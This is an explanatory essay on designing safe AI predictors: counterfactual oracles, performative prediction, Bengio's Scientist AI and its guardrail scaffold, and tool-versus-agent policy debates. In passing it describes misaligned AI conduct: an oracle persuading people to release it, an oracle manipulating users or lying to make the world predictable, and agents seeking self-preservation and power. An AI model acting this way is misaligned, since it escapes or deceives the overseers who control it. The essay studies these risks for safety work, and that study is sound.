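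Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. This holds only if the forecast does not affect the event. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that when the forecast does affect the event, every strictly proper rule fails in some cases. These include cases where people react only mildly and just one forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the probabilities that result from making it. Under fairly weak assumptions, a self-consistent forecast strictly between the extremes almost never gets the best score. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts missed the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.10.

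A better scoring rule can help with yes-or-no questions. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan constructed a simple class of rules that, in his model, removes the incentive to manipulate. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events, some rule will bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth. But such a rule has to penalize errors near some probabilities exponentially more than errors near others, so a program trained on it might forecast badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts.

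Changing how the program learns works better. The developers can treat the public's reaction as fixed each time they adjust the forecast, so the program is never rewarded for making the outcome more predictable. If the newspaper prints 90%, the true chance is 82%, so the next forecast is 82%. That makes the chance about 76%, and the forecasts gradually approach 50%.

This removes the incentive to steer, but forecasts still influence people. Oesterheld and colleagues describe another bank, whose customers react in a more complicated way, so that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. If the developers repeat the same adjustment for this bank, any starting forecast below 60% leads to 10% and any above it leads to 90%. Whether the bank is likely to survive can therefore depend on an arbitrary starting forecast.

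People do adjust their behavior to predictions, at least in the laboratory. In one study from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI predicted their choice. The AI's accuracy rose when it always predicted two boxes, because people changed what they did, but stayed about the same when it always predicted one. An observer who saw only the rising accuracy could have concluded that the AI was getting better at predicting people.

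### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a machine called a counterfactual oracle. It answers each question once, and then one of two things happens:

1. Usually, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down. People read the answer only after that.
2. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits to see what happens in the world, then scores the answer for accuracy.

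The oracle can gain only in the second case, when its answer is hidden and can't influence anyone. Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of a run when the newspaper prints no forecast. The expected loss for a hidden answer p is then 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is lowest at p = 0.3. Answers of 0 and 1, which were best before, now have expected losses of 0.3 and 0.7, compared with 0.21 for the true probability. If the system hides only one answer in a hundred, every expected loss shrinks by the same factor, so 0.3 is still the best answer.

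The oracle also has no reason to talk its way out of confinement. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent machine that would get the highest possible reward for escaping and could write a message that would persuade people to release it. Because the oracle's episode ends before anyone reads the message, escape would come too late to increase its reward for that episode. This argument holds only if the automatic scoring is safe from manipulation.

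The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if its answer were not published. If the newspaper prints a forecast of 30%, the actual chance of a run becomes 34%. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose investors reacted to its forecasts. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

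This is often what people want from a warning. A mayor who asks where the river will flood wants to know what would happen if nobody acted on the answer, so that she can prevent the flood. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about forecasts of future risks. It also describes a version in which the hidden answers occur only inside the model the machine uses for planning.

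The design suits only questions that an automatic process can check. To learn whether a new treatment works, doctors would have to test it when they cannot see the oracle's answer. They must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first could then be predicting a world that the second has influenced. The post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises a deeper problem, which is that training is unlikely by default to produce an oracle that ignores all its own effects. It argues that the counterfactuals people know how to implement are less safe than some they don't know how to implement.

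A counterfactual oracle still maximizes a reward. Christiano asked whether it needed a reward, and Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that a program that only predicts the next item in a sequence could work the same way. A larger project, Scientist AI, also set out to build a predictor without goals.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, leads the project. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine answers questions by giving probabilities that take those theories into account.

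Suppose an AI agent runs the river town's floodgates and proposes to open them. The Scientist AI has two theories about the old wall downstream. The first, with a probability of 70%, is that the wall is sound, in which case opening the gates has a 1% chance of flooding homes. The second is that water has weakened the wall, and then the chance is 20%. The overall chance is

```
0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%
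```

If the town accepts at most a 5% risk, the system blocks the action. A program that relied only on the more likely theory would have reported a 1% risk and allowed the action. Bengio and colleagues call this use a guardrail. They also want the system to help human scientists with their research and help researchers work out how to build more intelligent AI safely.

Bengio and his colleagues argue that understanding is safer than acting because the dangers come mainly from goals. As Omohundro had argued, an agent has a reason to preserve itself and acquire power whatever its goal. Today's agents could pick up goals by imitating people or by being rewarded for results in training. A Scientist AI would treat such motives as facts to explain. Like a criminologist, it could predict a fraudster's lies without lying itself.

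They also expect more computing power to make their system safer. Its training objective has one best solution, which is the correct probabilities given the data and the starting assumptions. More computing power brings the system closer to that solution, but it could help an agent find loopholes in a badly specified goal. To guard against self-fulfilling predictions, people could ask the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

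In 2012 Yudkowsky asked for a tool design in exact terms, so that he could show where its mathematics went wrong. The 2025 paper contains no equations, but the mathematics followed in 2026.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define their predictor by both its training and its later behavior. They call a predictor disinterested if its training doesn't favor predictions because of the outcomes they bring about. Their design has three main requirements.

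**The data must separate facts from claims.** The developers label every record as either an established fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a statement that somebody made. For example, "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward" is a true record of a false claim. The predictor also has to estimate whether the claim is true and use that estimate to explain why someone made it. It would therefore learn what led people to write a text, whereas ordinary language models learn to continue the text as its authors might.

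The predictor must train toward a fixed target, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting assumptions and a fixed collection of data. Those probabilities can be wrong if the data are poor. "Honest" here means that the predictor's answers do not depend on the effects they might have.

Developers must not reward a predictor, or choose between two versions of it, based on what its answers cause in the world. They may train it to predict those consequences, and may later include the real outcomes in a new predictor's training data.

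To make the last requirement precise, Bengio and colleagues say that training must work the same way if future outcomes that the starting assumptions treat alike are swapped. In their example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and announcing that it will probably go up makes it more likely to do so. A predictor could drive the number to +10 by announcing "up" whenever the number is below +10 and "down" whenever it is above it. A predictor that met the requirement would have to treat −10 as the mirror image of +10, so it could not favor one over the other. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still drive the number back to zero, which is its own mirror image.

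### The predictor and the program around it

In this design, the predictor returns only probabilities and keeps no memory from one question to the next. An ordinary program called the scaffold decides which questions to ask it and which answers to release. Any goals belong in the scaffold, where people can read them.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a specified harm compared with withholding the answer. It measures the increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. If the increase exceeds a limit set by the developers, the scaffold withholds the answer. For example, a rise in probability from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by about 0.7, which would exceed a limit of 0.5.

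The scaffold also handles self-fulfilling predictions by looking for a forecast q that the predictor would still give, given that the newspaper will print q. For the first bank, q is 50%. For the bank with three self-consistent forecasts, the scaffold must choose by a written rule that people can inspect, such as taking the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which here is 10%. The forecast still steers the outcome, but in a direction that people have chosen. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes to avoid the choice by reporting a set of values.

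A predictor may need fresh information, as Karnofsky's critics had pointed out. Bengio and colleagues allow the system to search databases, run simulations or use other software if the result makes the answer to the current question more accurate, the result reaches the predictor only as information, and the process does not train the predictor to influence the world. For example, the scaffold could read a river gauge before forecasting a flood, but the developers could not reward the predictor for opening a floodgate that made the river easier to forecast. Most of today's agents fail the last condition because their developers train them on the results of their actions.

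### What the theorem proves

The main theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the risk of the specified harm above a chosen limit. The theorem applies at every stage of training, when the predictor may still be far from its target:

```
chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R
```

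All possible predictors can be grouped by their training loss. In each group, some fraction would be dangerous if the network's settings were random, as they are before training. R is the largest of these fractions, and C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any group. If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the chance is at most one in a billion.

The proof takes only a few lines, because it just averages over the groups. The real question is whether R and C are small.

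Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider require many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only by wrongly approving 100 messages to each. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of those mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that would make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They argue that C is small because nothing in training favors dangerous predictors, so these could become more common only by accident.

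The chatbot calculation depends on the mistakes being independent, but the theorem does not assume this and Bengio and colleagues do not claim it. A predictor that misread one common way of expressing despair might make thousands of the mistakes for that reason. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare because it would conflict with other things the predictor had learned about the same words. In practice, no one can compute R or C directly. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

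The argument also depends on the ideal predictor being safe behind the same guardrail. A hundred answers that each raise the risk slightly could together raise it a great deal, so somebody has to check the total risk. People must also specify which harm to prevent. Bengio and colleagues note that a definition of harm able to withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem. They think their own definition can be imperfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and the predictor is not trying to get around it.

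Several parts of the design remain unbuilt. Bengio and colleagues specify what labeling facts and claims must achieve but give no algorithm for doing it. They also leave open whether a network could hold beliefs that it never expresses in words. They partly address the explanation problem by having the system reason through written statements whose probabilities affect its final answer, so that a plausible explanation with no bearing on the answer would make the system less accurate.

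### Is answering questions a way of acting?

*From AGI to ASI*, written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, accepts that high intelligence could in theory exist without agency, but argues that an oracle that interacts with the world over time is already an agent, and the texts it produces are its actions. Even if its only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable. It could also manipulate its users into asking easier questions, as Bostrom's oracle did by lying.

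This is a strong objection to a predictor that developers reward for its accuracy over time. In theory, the disinterested predictor avoids it, because its data are fixed before training and later errors cannot change its score. Its answers still affect the people who read them, but its training never favored one effect over another.

A predictor's owners would need discipline to keep it free of goals. A company that compared two versions by how often customers came back, and kept the more popular one, would be selecting for effects on people. Gwern had suspected that Google Maps was becoming an agent in this way. The 2026 requirements forbid such comparisons, but companies normally develop software this way.

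### Competition and misuse

Gwern had also argued that agents would outcompete tools because they work faster and learn from what they do. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can act without its predictor having goals. The scaffold can run searches and carry out plans. It can also take proposals from an untrusted agent, with the predictor checking each proposed action. They also argue that their predictor could in principle do anything a language model can, since the labels only add information to the text.

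This answers the objection that the system would be useless, but it gives up much of the guarantee. The theorem covers the predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built around it to later work. A scaffold that uses an excellent predictor to pursue profit could be as dangerous as any other agent, unless its guardrail detects the harm. The reply also doesn't show that companies would accept the extra cost and delay. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that the systems with the greatest impact will be fully autonomous agents, because human oversight is slow and expensive.

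Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their argument. An honest predictor could tell a criminal which of two plans to poison a reservoir is more likely to work. The guardrail could withhold the answer, but whoever controls the scaffold can also change what the guardrail blocks. Karnofsky had conceded in 2011 that a tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, and this remains true of a more honest predictor.

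### Building tools by law

If tools are safer but companies prefer agents, governments could require tools. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A chess program, for example, has only high intelligence. He wanted governments to prevent companies from building systems with all three by limiting computing power and imposing strict legal liability. He also wanted governments to encourage powerful tools that stay under human control.

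*From AGI to ASI* gives several general arguments against capping AI progress. Caps could delay advances in medicine and climate science. If only some countries adopt them, development may move to the others. Countries that adopt powerful technologies also tend to gain influence over those that refuse, so each has a reason to break an agreement. But the paper also cites research in which the public strongly supported regulation even when told that it would slow the benefits.

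A ban on autonomy is also hard to enforce, since a few lines of code can turn a language model that answers questions into an agent. Computing power is much easier to measure, but a limit on it would apply equally to agents and to predictors without goals. Scientist AI is supposed to become safer with more computing power, so a strict enough limit could hinder the kind of tool that Aguirre wants people to build.
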